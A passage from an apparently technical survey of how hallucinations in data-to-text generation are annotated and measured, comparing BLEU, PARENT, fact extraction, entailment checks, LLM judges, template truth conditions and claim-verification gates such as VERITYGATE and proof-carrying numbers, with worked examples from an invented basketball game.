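Suppose two people check 100 statements and each marks ten as hallucinations, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 statements: five that both marked and 85 that neither did. We would expect them to agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The raw figure of 90 per cent sounds much better, even though each person missed half of what the other marked.

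Annotators can agree very closely when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified answers and reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three annotators judged real chatbot conversations without verified answers and reached only 0.59 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The lack of verified answers is a likely reason for the lower figure, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

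Annotators also find it easier to agree that a text contains an error than on exactly which words are wrong. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied material, two annotators agreed on 91.8 per cent of whole responses but 78.8 per cent of marked passages. Thomson and colleagues saw small differences in which words annotators marked, such as whether to include "the" before a team's name. These differences do not affect a count of errors, but they can lower the score of an automatic measure that has to find the same words.

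Wrong names and wrong numbers seem the most reliable categories in the basketball study, because annotators can look up both and the four checkers never confused one with the other. Across all categories, all four checkers agreed with the listed category for 84 per cent of the 796 errors they reviewed. Many of the confusions were between wrong numbers and wrong words, because phrases such as "a pair" could count as either.

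Annotators agree easily on simple wrong words, such as "won" for "lost", but less reliably on words that express a judgement. The checkers considered few of the 796 errors subjective, but two annotators had to agree on an error before it was listed, so most of the disputed cases would have been left out.

Unsupported additions are easy to label if the source is short and annotators compare the text with nothing else. "Not checkable" is a less stable category because it depends on how hard someone looks. Thomson and colleagues asked annotators to go back no more than five games. Some annotators realised they could still disprove a claim that a team had won four of its last eight games if it had lost the last five. Annotators often disagreed about whether an error was "not checkable" or a wrong word or number.

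There is too little evidence to call labels for misleading context reliable. The neural systems averaged between 0.2 and 1.1 such errors per text, and checkers sometimes confused them with wrong names. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* still uses "misleading" as one of its four error labels, alongside "incorrect", "uncheckable" and "other". That study used three experienced researchers instead of crowd workers because the task was so complex.

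Annotators can label omissions reliably only if someone has decided what the text should include, as in WebNLG. For RotoWire, Thomson and colleagues did not count omissions as errors because no 300-word report could include all the data.

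## How well do automatic measures detect unfaithful text?

No automatic measure catches every kind of unfaithful text. The better ones find most wrong values and omissions when the source is short, but they are worse at detecting unsupported additions. BLEU, long a standard score in this field, can give a false sentence a higher score than a true one.

### Word overlap

BLEU compares sequences of one to four words. For each length n, pₙ is the share of the generated text's sequences that also occur in the reference text. The score is

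BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The length penalty is 1 unless the text is shorter than the reference. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

Suppose that the reference for the invented game contains the sentence "Reyes had 27 points and 5 rebounds for North", and that two systems produce these versions of it:

| Generated sentence | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
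| Reyes had 27 points and 7 rebounds for North | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |
| Reyes scored 27 points and took 5 rebounds for North | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0.39 |

The false sentence scores higher because it differs from the reference by only one word. The true one uses different verbs, so it shares fewer word sequences with the reference. The formula penalizes a wrong number no more than a harmless synonym.

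The formula doesn't include the source either, so a text can score higher for repeating an unsupported detail in the reference. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports correlations of only 0.08 to 0.23 between BLEU scores and people's ratings of how informative texts about restaurants and hotels were. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores and ratings put the texts in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

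### Overlap that also consults the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed a measure called PARENT for references that contain extra information. It gives each word sequence g in the generated text a credit between 0 and 1:

credit(g) = m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)

Here m(g) is 1 if the sequence occurs in the reference and 0 if it does not, with a fraction if the text repeats the sequence more often than the reference does. w(g) estimates how likely the table is to support the sequence. In the simplest version, it is the share of the words in g that appear anywhere in the table, including the column labels. PARENT's precision combines the average credits for sequences of one to four words.

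Its recall has two parts:

recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the table)^λ

Word sequences in the reference count for less if the table does not support them, so a system loses little by omitting a band name that appears only in the reference. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much covering the table matters. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues changed the table part of the score to reward only coverage of the highlighted cells, since a good sentence should ignore the others.

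Three descriptions of the drummer Michael Dahlquist clearly show the difference from BLEU. His reference text names a band, Silkworm, that is not in his table.

| Description, after his name and dates | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU puts the false description first and PARENT puts it last.

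Dhingra and colleagues also collected 8,800 judgements in which crowd workers chose the better of two descriptions. Across four very different kinds of system, BLEU had a correlation of 0.55 with the workers' preferences and the simple version of PARENT had 0.91. The workers considered naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness, so this did not test faithfulness alone. PARENT was much less useful for individual sentences. It agreed with people about which of two texts was better only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for BLEU and 50 per cent for guessing.

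PARENT can also miss a value that comes from the wrong row. If a sentence gives Reyes 7 rebounds, "7" earns no credit because it is in neither the reference nor the table. But if the sentence gives him Okoro's 17, both "17" and "17 rebounds" earn full credit, because those words are somewhere in the table. This problem matters less for WikiBio, where each table describes one person, than for a box score with many players.

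An invented "home crowd" would earn no credit unless the reference mentioned one too. Dhingra and colleagues think a system is unlikely to invent the same detail as the reference. That seems right for the name Silkworm, but less so for "home crowd", which is a stock phrase in sports writing.

### Fact extraction

A stricter approach is to extract facts from the text and look them up. The RotoWire program from Wiseman and colleagues does this by pairing each name with the numbers in the same sentence. The flawed description of the invented game was:

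> North beat South 103-95. Reyes led with 27 points and 7 rebounds before a home crowd.

The first sentence contains four pairs. The program should label North–103 and South–95 as points, and reject North–95 and South–103 as unrelated. The second sentence gives Reyes–27 as points and Reyes–7 as rebounds. If the program makes no mistakes, it extracts four facts, of which three match the box score:

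- relation precision = extracted facts that match the source ÷ all extracted facts = 3 ÷ 4 = 75 per cent
- coverage = source values that the text reports correctly ÷ source values = 3 ÷ 6 = 50 per cent

The false claim about the home crowd contains no number, so the calculation leaves it out. Correcting the 7 to a 5 would raise precision to 100 per cent, even though the false claim would still be in the text.

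Wiseman and colleagues' recall measure, content selection, compares the text with what a human writer chose to report, not with the whole source. If the writer gave the final score, Reyes's 27 points and both of Okoro's figures, the flawed description would match three of the five facts, for a score of 60 per cent. Leaving out Reyes's rebounds would not lower the score, because the writer left them out too.

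The extraction program also makes mistakes. It was more than 90 per cent accurate on RotoWire texts it had not trained on, but it found only about 60 per cent of the facts that the box scores supported. A wrong number that it fails to extract does not lower the score.

Each new kind of data also needs its own extraction program. Dhingra and colleagues trained one for WikiBio, whose tables have no fixed set of columns, but it reached an F1 score of only 35 per cent. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 per cent is perfect.) A measure based on this program still ranked systems fairly well, with a 0.75 correlation to people's preferences. Many extraction mistakes probably cancel out over a thousand texts, but they make the program unreliable for checking a single text.

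### Entailment in two directions

An entailment model predicts whether one passage follows from another, so it can handle words as well as numbers. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) uses such a model to check whether each text follows from its source and whether the source follows from the text.

A program first turns every fact in the source into a simple sentence. The model then checks for omissions by testing whether each of these sentences follows from the generated text, and for hallucinations by testing whether the whole text follows from all the source sentences together. In each check, the model gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, and the text passes if entailment is the most likely.

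For the flawed description, a perfect entailment model would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Text → "North scored 103 points" | Pass |
| Text → "South scored 95 points" | Pass |
| Text → "Reyes scored 27 points" | Pass |
| Text → "Reyes took 5 rebounds" | Fail |
| Text → "Okoro scored 23 points" | Fail |
| Text → "Okoro took 17 rebounds" | Fail |
| All source facts → the whole text | Fail |

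The method would flag three omissions and a hallucination. It would count Reyes's rebounds as omitted, although the text mentions them with the wrong number. A developer also couldn't tell from the result whether the hallucination was the 7 or the home crowd. But if someone corrected the 7, the text would still fail because of the home crowd, which fact extraction would miss.

The probabilities from the model in Dušek and Kasner's method are a poor way to separate contradictions from unsupported additions. In one of their examples, the source says that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The text says that you can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The method correctly reports an omission and a hallucination, but the model gives a probability of 0.87 that the text contradicts "Blue Spice is a pub", although the text just doesn't mention it. This does no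 harm here because the method only needs to know whether a check failed.

On the E2E restaurant data, Dušek and Kasner's method agreed with a hand-written checking script 93 per cent of the time about whether a text had an error. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers more than 75 per cent of the time. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that their method was right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones. They were judging their own method, but the crowd workers often gave low ratings to accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organised, which plausibly explains some of the WebNLG disagreements.

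The method is less accurate on text with varied wording. It agreed with experts' labels on 98 per cent of the outputs of the neural generator TGen, but on only 70 per cent of human-written descriptions. It sometimes rejected reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20. Current language models also vary their wording, so the method may be less accurate on their output than on TGen's.

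The omission check suits WebNLG but not basketball reports, which are meant to leave out most of the data. For such reports, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only for hallucinations, unless someone has already selected the facts to report. They did not test the method on long texts.

### When BLEU and entailment disagree

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* found that entailment and BLEU can move in opposite directions. Its main model, LLaDA, is a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers gave it the highlighted cells from 500 ToTTo tables, and some prompts also included examples of similar tables with their reference sentences. An entailment model estimated the probability that each generated sentence followed from its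 cells.

| Examples in the prompt | LLaDA: BLEU | LLaDA: entailment | Fine-tuned LLaDA: BLEU | Fine-tuned LLaDA: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

Adding five examples to the prompt raised LLaDA's BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0, while entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Of these ten settings, the fine-tuned model with one example had the highest BLEU score and the lowest entailment.

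One of the test items suggests why. The cells give the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn. The reference says Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn, but her name is not in the cells, probably because the table came from her own Wikipedia page. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. Examples like this would teach a model to name an actor even when the input doesn't contain one. Despite the annotators' editing, some ToTTo references evidently still contain names that a model can't get from the highlighted cells.

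The human check was too small to confirm the fall in entailment. The researchers read 30 texts from each of four models, all written with three examples in the prompt, so they did not compare LLaDA's texts with and without examples. The results for those four models were:

| Model | Average entailment | Texts judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.31 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned LLaDA | 0.53 | 27% |
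| LLaDA | 0.62 | 47% |

Entailment scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human check. But two models that produced no faithful texts still averaged 0.3, so the score does not estimate the share of faithful texts. The human labels also have problems, since GPT-Neo's four categories add up to only 64 per cent. The study shows that BLEU scores can rise while the text becomes less well supported by the source. It does not show how often this happens with today's leading models, because the models tested were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

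### LLM judges that give scores

An LLM judge can compare a text with its data without templates or a reference. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared LLM judges with older measures, 29 in all. They used 100 texts from WebNLG and 100 from a new dataset that could not have been in any measure's training data. Three people rated each text from 1 to 3 for how correctly it represented the triples.

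All 29 measures compared the text directly with the triples, so the BLEU result does not show how well BLEU works in its usual use, with human-written references. The table shows how some of the measures correlate with the human ratings. SBERT turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. BLEURT is a network trained to score how well two texts match.

| Measure | WebNLG | New dataset |
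|---|---|---|
| Average of three LLM judges | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Command-r-plus, one of the three judges | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| SBERT (cosine) | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-1, another word-overlap score | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The highest correlation in the study was 0.73, for BLEURT on the new dataset after a program had replaced the triples' special characters with spaces. With only 100 texts, the true value could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.81, so the small differences at the top of the table are weak evidence that one measure is better than another. The evidence that word overlap performs poorly is much stronger.

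Replacing the special characters affected the LLM judges very differently. On WebNLG, the correlation for their average fell from 0.64 to 0.37, while on the new dataset it barely changed. Huidrom and colleagues suspect that the judges had been trained on WebNLG, which is public, and had partly been recognising which texts and triples belonged together.

The 29 measures did not include PARENT, fact extraction or two-way entailment, so the study doesn't show whether LLM judges are better than these three. Its judges were also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

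### LLM judges that mark errors

A developer can't tell from a single score what to fix, so some researchers ask an LLM judge to mark the words that are wrong. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, the judge is given the data and the text and must list each error with a reason, the exact words and an error type. For the invented game, a good judge would mark "7" as incorrect and "before a home crowd" as not checkable. It could not mark the missing facts about Okoro, because the text contains no words about them to mark.

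Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared judges of this kind with people on generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They scored agreement by how many characters two annotators' marks shared, which can understate agreement. If a person marks "7" and the judge marks "7 rebounds", they have found the same error but share only one of the judge's ten characters, so precision is 0.1, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.18.

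The judges agreed only moderately with people overall, although some models agreed with crowd workers about as well as qualified crowd workers agreed with each other. The instructions made a large difference. In a preliminary test on 84 texts, Llama 3.3 had an F1 score of 0.20 against the researchers' own labels with detailed guidelines and 0.11 without them. When the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, often because it generated an argument against marking an error, and its F1 score fell to 0.09.

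In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the longer of two sets of summaries. The F1 score between their annotations was 0.34, counting any overlap regardless of error type. The score between one of them and the model Gemma 3, which used the "not checkable" label too rarely, was only 0.16. A judge can also misidentify the problem. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) gave models texts with a known fault, and the strongest model explained it correctly in about two-thirds of cases. None of those texts came from data-to-text systems.

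### Labelling every fact

A newer approach is to train a model to label each fact in the source and each extra fact in the text. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, use four labels (correct, incorrect, omitted and extra) and calculate two scores from them:

- precision = correct ÷ (correct + extra + incorrect)
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + omitted + incorrect)

The flawed description gets 103, 95 and 27 right, gets Reyes's rebounds wrong, omits Okoro's two figures and adds the home crowd. Precision is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1), or 60 per cent, and recall is 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1), or 50 per cent. Precision is lower than the 75 per cent from fact extraction because this method counts the crowd as an error. This method is the only one here that would identify all the faults separately.

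The researchers created training examples by automatically altering the data in matching pairs of data and text. Adding a triple to the data created an omission in the text, removing one created an extra fact, and changing one created an incorrect fact. They then tested the trained models, and some prompted ones, on similar artificial errors in WebNLG. The table gives F1 scores.

| Judge | Extra | Omitted | Incorrect |
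|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 18.0 | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 13.2 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 79.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 81.3 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

Extra facts were the hardest to label for every trained model. A model can copy the triple for an omitted or incorrect fact from the source, but it has to construct the triple for an extra fact from the text.

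GPT-5.1's score of 18 probably makes it look worse at finding additions than it is. A triple counted only if its subject, relation and object exactly matched the expected answer. A judge could notice the home crowd but get no credit for writing "game, crowd, home" when the answer was "North, venue, home". The trained models had an advantage because they had learned WebNLG's names for relations. Still, the hand check of Nemotron-3-Ultra's WebNLG texts showed that LLM judges have missed additions in ordinary output too.

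The trained models' lead disappeared on less artificial errors. On KELM, a large collection of automatically written texts about Wikidata facts, annotators checked the errors that each model reported and added any it had missed. Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 68.9 and GPT-5.1 had 68.1. Performance on the artificial errors also did not reliably predict agreement with people. Qwen3-14B was slightly better than Qwen3-8B on those errors, but its precision scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ones, compared with 0.89 for the smaller model.

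Testing for additions is difficult partly because people's labels are unreliable. In the E2E challenge, crowd workers' agreement on whether a text added information was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the measures that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested matched these labels well. Two-way entailment did best, with an F1 score of 32, and the trained models scored between 19 and 24.

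Some other measures give separate precision and recall scores without labelling each fact. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data* (2025) presents one that works in seven languages, including Irish and Xhosa, and needs no reference texts. Its scores can show that a system tends to add or omit too much, but a person still has to find the faulty words.

### What happens when a system optimises a flawed measure

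A measure's blind spots matter more when developers use it to choose or train a system. Suppose a neural generator writes two sentences about Reyes, and a program keeps the one with the higher relation precision:

| Candidate | Relation precision |
|---|---|
| Reyes had 27 points and 7 rebounds. | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Reyes had 27 points before a home crowd. | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

Each sentence contains one hallucination, but the program always keeps the sentence whose hallucination the measure can't detect. Over thousands of choices, wrong numbers become rarer, while invented background details remain. The average score rises, and the remaining errors are mostly in smooth, plausible wording that readers have little reason to question. Training a generator to raise the score would have a similar effect. BLEU can be even worse, because it rewards an invented home crowd whenever the reference mentions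 one.

Dhingra and colleagues compared 13 versions of the same network that differed only in their settings. All of them wrote fluently, so they differed mainly in how much they reported and how accurate it was. The correlation between people's preferences and the word-overlap score ROUGE was −0.59, so people tended to prefer the versions with lower ROUGE scores. A developer who tuned the network by ROUGE would probably have made it worse. The correlation was 0.41 for BLEU and 0.76 for PARENT.

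Even a perfect measure of faithfulness could be a bad target on its own, because a system could get full marks by saying almost nothing. Developers therefore need to measure coverage too.

It also helps to judge the final texts with a measure other than the one used to select them, as long as it tracks faithfulness. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used their model's labels to tell language models how to revise texts from a system that was already strong on WebNLG. They judged the revisions mainly by their similarity to references. In the main results, BLEU started at 53.8 and ended between 53.7 and 53.9, but we can tell little from these scores about whether the revised texts were more faithful.

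### Choosing a measure for each kind of error

The best choice depends on which errors matter most and on whether the text should report the whole source.

| What to detect | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, including values from the wrong row | Fact extraction | Needs a program for each kind of data and misses facts it can't extract |
| Wrong names or relations in short inputs | A trained model that labels each fact | May do worse on real errors than on artificial ones |
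| Omissions | Entailment checks on each source fact, or a trained model | Needs a list of facts that the text should report |
| Unsupported additions | An entailment check on the whole text, followed by a human reader | Doesn't identify the faulty words and may reject fair paraphrases |
| Accurate facts that mislead | Human readers | Expensive, and people may disagree |
| Differences in fluency between systems | BLEU with good references | Says little about whether an individual text is accurate |

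BLEU is in the last row because of Dhingra and colleagues' analysis of nine WebNLG systems. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.86 for grammar, 0.81 for fluency and 0.78 for agreement with the data. On the last of these, a version of PARENT reached 0.88.

LLM judges can look for all these errors, and they are convenient when a dataset has no references or extraction program. But a developer should first compare a judge with careful human labels for each type of error, because a judge can correlate well with the labels overall and still detect additions poorly. Researchers who compare two conditions also need to check that the judge is equally accurate in both. For claims that depend on arithmetic, such as "led" or "the highest of the season", running code on the data is safer than any of these measures.

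## Which parts of a generated text can be checked mechanically?

A program can check whether a name or number in a text occurs in the source, and it can recompute a comparison or a count. It can do this reliably only if someone has specified what each statement means and which part of the data it concerns. Judging what readers will infer from a text is still mostly a job for people.

Developers of a template system can do much of the checking before it writes anything, because they know every sentence it can produce. A neural generator can produce sentences nobody has seen before, so its developers have to check the finished texts.

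### Checking templates in advance

A truth condition states what the source must contain for a sentence to be true. The three templates for the invented basketball game could have these truth conditions:

| Template | Truth condition |
|---|---|
| WINNER beat LOSER SCORE. | WINNER has more points than LOSER, and SCORE gives their totals in that order. |
| WINNER routed LOSER SCORE. | The same, and the margin is at least 20 points. |
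| PLAYER had POINTS points and REBOUNDS rebounds for TEAM. | A single row of the player table contains all four values. |

They support a short argument:

1. If a template's truth condition holds, the filled-in sentence is true of the source.
2. The program prints a sentence only if its truth condition holds.
3. Therefore, every sentence that the program prints is true of the source.

In the invented game, for example, the program can't give Reyes Okoro's 17 rebounds, because no row contains both "Reyes" and "17".

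The conclusion covers every box score the program could receive, including untested ones. Tests on a sample of texts can't provide this assurance, because a sample without errors doesn't rule out a low error rate.

Real template systems already use conditions, but not all of them concern truth. In GoalGetter, the Dutch football system described in van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune's *Real vs. template-based natural language generation*, the rule that the result must come before any goal only keeps the report in a sensible order. A draft of the paper shows that the goal template's condition also excludes own goals, which keeps the report true, since "Kluivert scored" would otherwise credit him with a goal for Ajax when he had put the ball into his own net.

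### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on the developer stating each truth condition correctly. If the developer forgot about own goals, the program would follow its rules perfectly and still mislead readers. A computer can test whether a condition holds, but a person has to judge whether the condition matches the meaning of the sentence. This can be hard even for simple sentences. Van Deemter and colleagues give the example of a template announcing that a train "is leaving" a town "now". A program should use it only close to the departure time, and someone has to decide how close that is.

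Sometimes a sentence has no truth condition that can be checked against the source, because the source lacks the necessary data. Trying to write down a truth condition for each sentence would have exposed the invented fixtures in Wiseman and colleagues' basketball reports, since a box score contains nothing about the next game.

The argument also assumes that the code does what the developer intended. The unfilled labels in Gannett's sports stories came from bugs, not from badly worded templates. But rules make such faults easier to find. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), software engineers could trace words in a text to the lines of code that produced them.

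A sentence's meaning can also change when a program shortens it or combines it with another. Suppose a system prints "Reyes outscored Okoro. He had 17 rebounds." The second sentence is true if "he" means Okoro, but most readers will think it means Reyes. So the program has to check the pronoun as well as the number.

Joining sentences causes similar problems. GoalGetter has a separate template for sentences such as "A and B got a red card", with its own condition on who "A and B" are. Joining is safe here because the sentence is true if each player got a card. But suppose a program joins two true sentences, "Reyes led his team in scoring" and "Okoro led his team in scoring", to make "Reyes and Okoro led their team in scoring". The new sentence suggests that the two men play for the same team.

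Accurate sentences can imply something false when they are placed side by side. Reiter (2022), in *Pragmatic correctness is a challenge for NLG*, describes medical summaries which reported that a nurse had given a baby morphine and then that the baby's temperature had risen. Doctors often concluded that the morphine had caused the rise. Checking whether each sentence is true would not prevent this error.

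Mentioning a fact can also make it seem important. Reiter (2020), in *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong*, discusses a basketball report generated by a neural system that singled out Khris Middleton's eight points. An annotator objected that this made Middleton seem like a key player, although five of his teammates had scored more. Reiter was unsure whether to call this an accuracy error.

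The same report called a team's 36 per cent success rate on three-point shots "meager", although the league average was 35 per cent and the other team had managed only 25. A developer could prevent this mistake by allowing "meager" only for percentages below both figures, but readers might still disagree about borderline cases. For SumTime, a system that wrote weather forecasts, Reiter and his colleagues studied how forecasters used words and how readers understood them, then had the system use the least ambiguous words. Reiter reports that some users preferred its forecasts to human-written ones for this reason.

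The argument for templates does not apply to omissions. Developers can require certain content, such as a sentence on each of the two top scorers, and a program can check for that too.

The argument also can't show that the source itself is accurate. A full box score would allow a partial check, because the players' points should add up to the team's total. That check would catch a single wrong number, but not ten points credited to the wrong teammate.

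### Checking names and numbers after generation

A language model can be made to declare the facts behind each statement it writes in a form that a program can check. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program calculated which one to three cards would best suit a customer's spending, and a language model then explained the choice as a list of claims. For each claim, the model had to declare the claim's type, the evidence it relied on, and the names and numbers it used.

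VERITYGATE applies four checks, which Gupta calls gates, to these declarations. A claim that fails any gate does not reach the customer.

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence identifiers | Every piece of evidence cited exists. | Citing item 40 when there are only 22 (an invented example) |
| 2. Entities | Every declared name is on a list of allowed names. | Comparing a card with "amex-gold", which is not on the list |
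| 3. Numbers | Every declared number exactly matches one on a list of allowed numbers, or is 0, 1, 2 or 3. | Promising 4 per cent cashback on dining when 4 is not on the list |
| 4. Claim types | The claim cites the kind of evidence that its type requires. | Justifying a card's annual fee with evidence about which card is best for dining |

Gupta used 50 spending profiles, three customer goals and three language models, which gives 450 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote one explanation with all the evidence and one with only a brief summary of the recommendation, for a total of 900 explanations.

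When the models had all the evidence, VERITYGATE rejected 80.3 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's claims, 59.9 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's and 47.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The rejected claims were not necessarily hallucinations. In Sonnet's explanations, the checker found 985 errors at the claim-type gate and one at the other three gates combined. The prompt labelled each piece of evidence with its type but did not explain which type each kind of claim had to cite. Sonnet's rejection rate therefore mostly reflects violations of this unstated rule.

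The claim-type gate was a fairly sensible rule. Three people looked at 25 claims that had failed it, and in 22 cases a majority agreed that the cited evidence did not reasonably support the claim. However, a claim that cites the wrong evidence can still be true.

GPT-4o-mini did worse on the other gates. Its 150 explanations contained 388 number errors, although some were only differences in format, while Sonnet's contained none.

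### Repairing claims and losing them

After the first check, Gupta sent each model its errors and asked for a corrected list of claims. This time the error messages did state the rule about evidence types. The table gives the results for explanations written with all the evidence.

| Model | Claims that passed, before repair | Claims that passed, after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before | Verified claims per explanation, after |
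|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate, but the small rise in its number of verified claims could be chance. Llama's pass rate did not change significantly, and it produced fewer verified claims. Sonnet's pass rate rose by about two percentage points, but customers would have received about half a verified claim less per explanation. Sonnet went from about 13.7 claims per explanation to 12.3, so its pass rate rose partly because it made fewer claims. A second round of repair made no clear difference for Sonnet.

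The pass rate can also mislead when comparing explanations written from different amounts of data. Before repair, 26.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's claims passed when it had only the summary, compared with 19.7 per cent when it had all the evidence. But the explanations based on the summary contained fewer verified claims, averaging 1.29 compared with 1.60 for those based on all the evidence.

Filtering sometimes left nothing of an explanation. Even after repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claims, compared with 1.3 per cent of Sonnet's. Gupta suggests using a template when this happens. The study did not test whether templates alone would have given customers better explanations.

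### The gap between the declarations and the prose

The number gate compares numbers as strings of characters, so it can reject a correct number that is formatted differently. For example, a model correctly reported spending of $6,000.00 on a card but declared the number as "6000.0". VERITYGATE rejected the claim because the allowed list had "6000.00". Three people read a separate sample of 25 claims, and all three accepted four that the checker had rejected, mainly because of formatting differences like this one. Comparing the numbers as quantities would fix these mismatches.

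Mismatches between the declarations and the prose are harder to fix. One claim in the sample mentioned "general purchases", a phrase that was not on the allowed list. The model had left the fields for names and numbers empty, so the checker had nothing to compare and accepted the claim. All three readers rejected it. The readers' majority verdict matched the checker's on only half of the claims they could decide, about what one would expect by chance. The sample was small, but it gives little reason to assume that "verified" prose is accurate.

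VERITYGATE also checks names and numbers separately. Suppose it had the invented box score, with both players on the list of names and all six point and rebound figures on the list of numbers. These claims show what would happen if each cited evidence of the right type:

| Claim | Names and numbers declared | Result | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes had 7 rebounds. | Reyes, 7 | Rejected | No |
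| Reyes had 7 rebounds. | Reyes | Accepted | No |
| Reyes had 17 rebounds. | Reyes, 17 | Accepted | No |
| Reyes had 3 rebounds. | Reyes, 3 | Accepted | No |
| North won by 8 points. | North, 8 | Rejected | Yes |

The checker accepts the 17 because Okoro's rebounds are on the list, and the 3 because it always allows small whole numbers. It rejects the correct margin because nobody has calculated 103 − 95 and added the result to the list.

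### Tying a number to the right fact

Misattributed numbers are common in at least one kind of text. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments. People checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether a number was present accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers.

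The researchers built a stricter checker, which works in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that matches the number after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching value, and keeps the best match.
3. It repeats the comparison with nearby false values, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the original number only if its labels match well enough and better than those of every false value.

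In one paper, the number 0.1000 matched 24 values in the files. The best match was an experimental setting, not a result, and its labels had too little in common with the sentence containing the number. The checker correctly did not certify the number.

People agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certifications, or 92 per cent. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and in two samples people traced 57 and 72 per cent of the uncertified ones to the right source. Deleting every uncertified number would therefore remove a lot of accurate information. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

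A system can avoid some of this searching by recording where each number came from as it writes. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that a language model tag each number with the ID of a record in the source. Before the text appears on screen, a separate program compares the number with the record and marks the number "verified" if they agree.

Developers choose how closely the number has to match the record. They might require exact equality for a drug dose but allow rounding for economic growth. In Solatorio's demonstration, a model gave the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.69 per cent, while the record had 5.69201612823412. The program displayed a warning because the rule required an exact match. The number would have passed under a rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places.

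Solatorio proves that a number can receive the mark only if it agrees with its record under the chosen rule. The proof relies on the program adding the mark only after a successful comparison, and it does not cover the words around the number. If a model wrote that Thailand's economy had grown by 5.69 per cent and tagged the number with the record for the Philippines, the number would still pass under a rule that allowed rounding. Untagged numbers appear without a mark, so the method is useful only if the model tags most numbers and readers notice when a mark is missing.

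A program can also insert the values itself, as in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. This prevents copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong field.

### Running code to check "all", "most" and "no"

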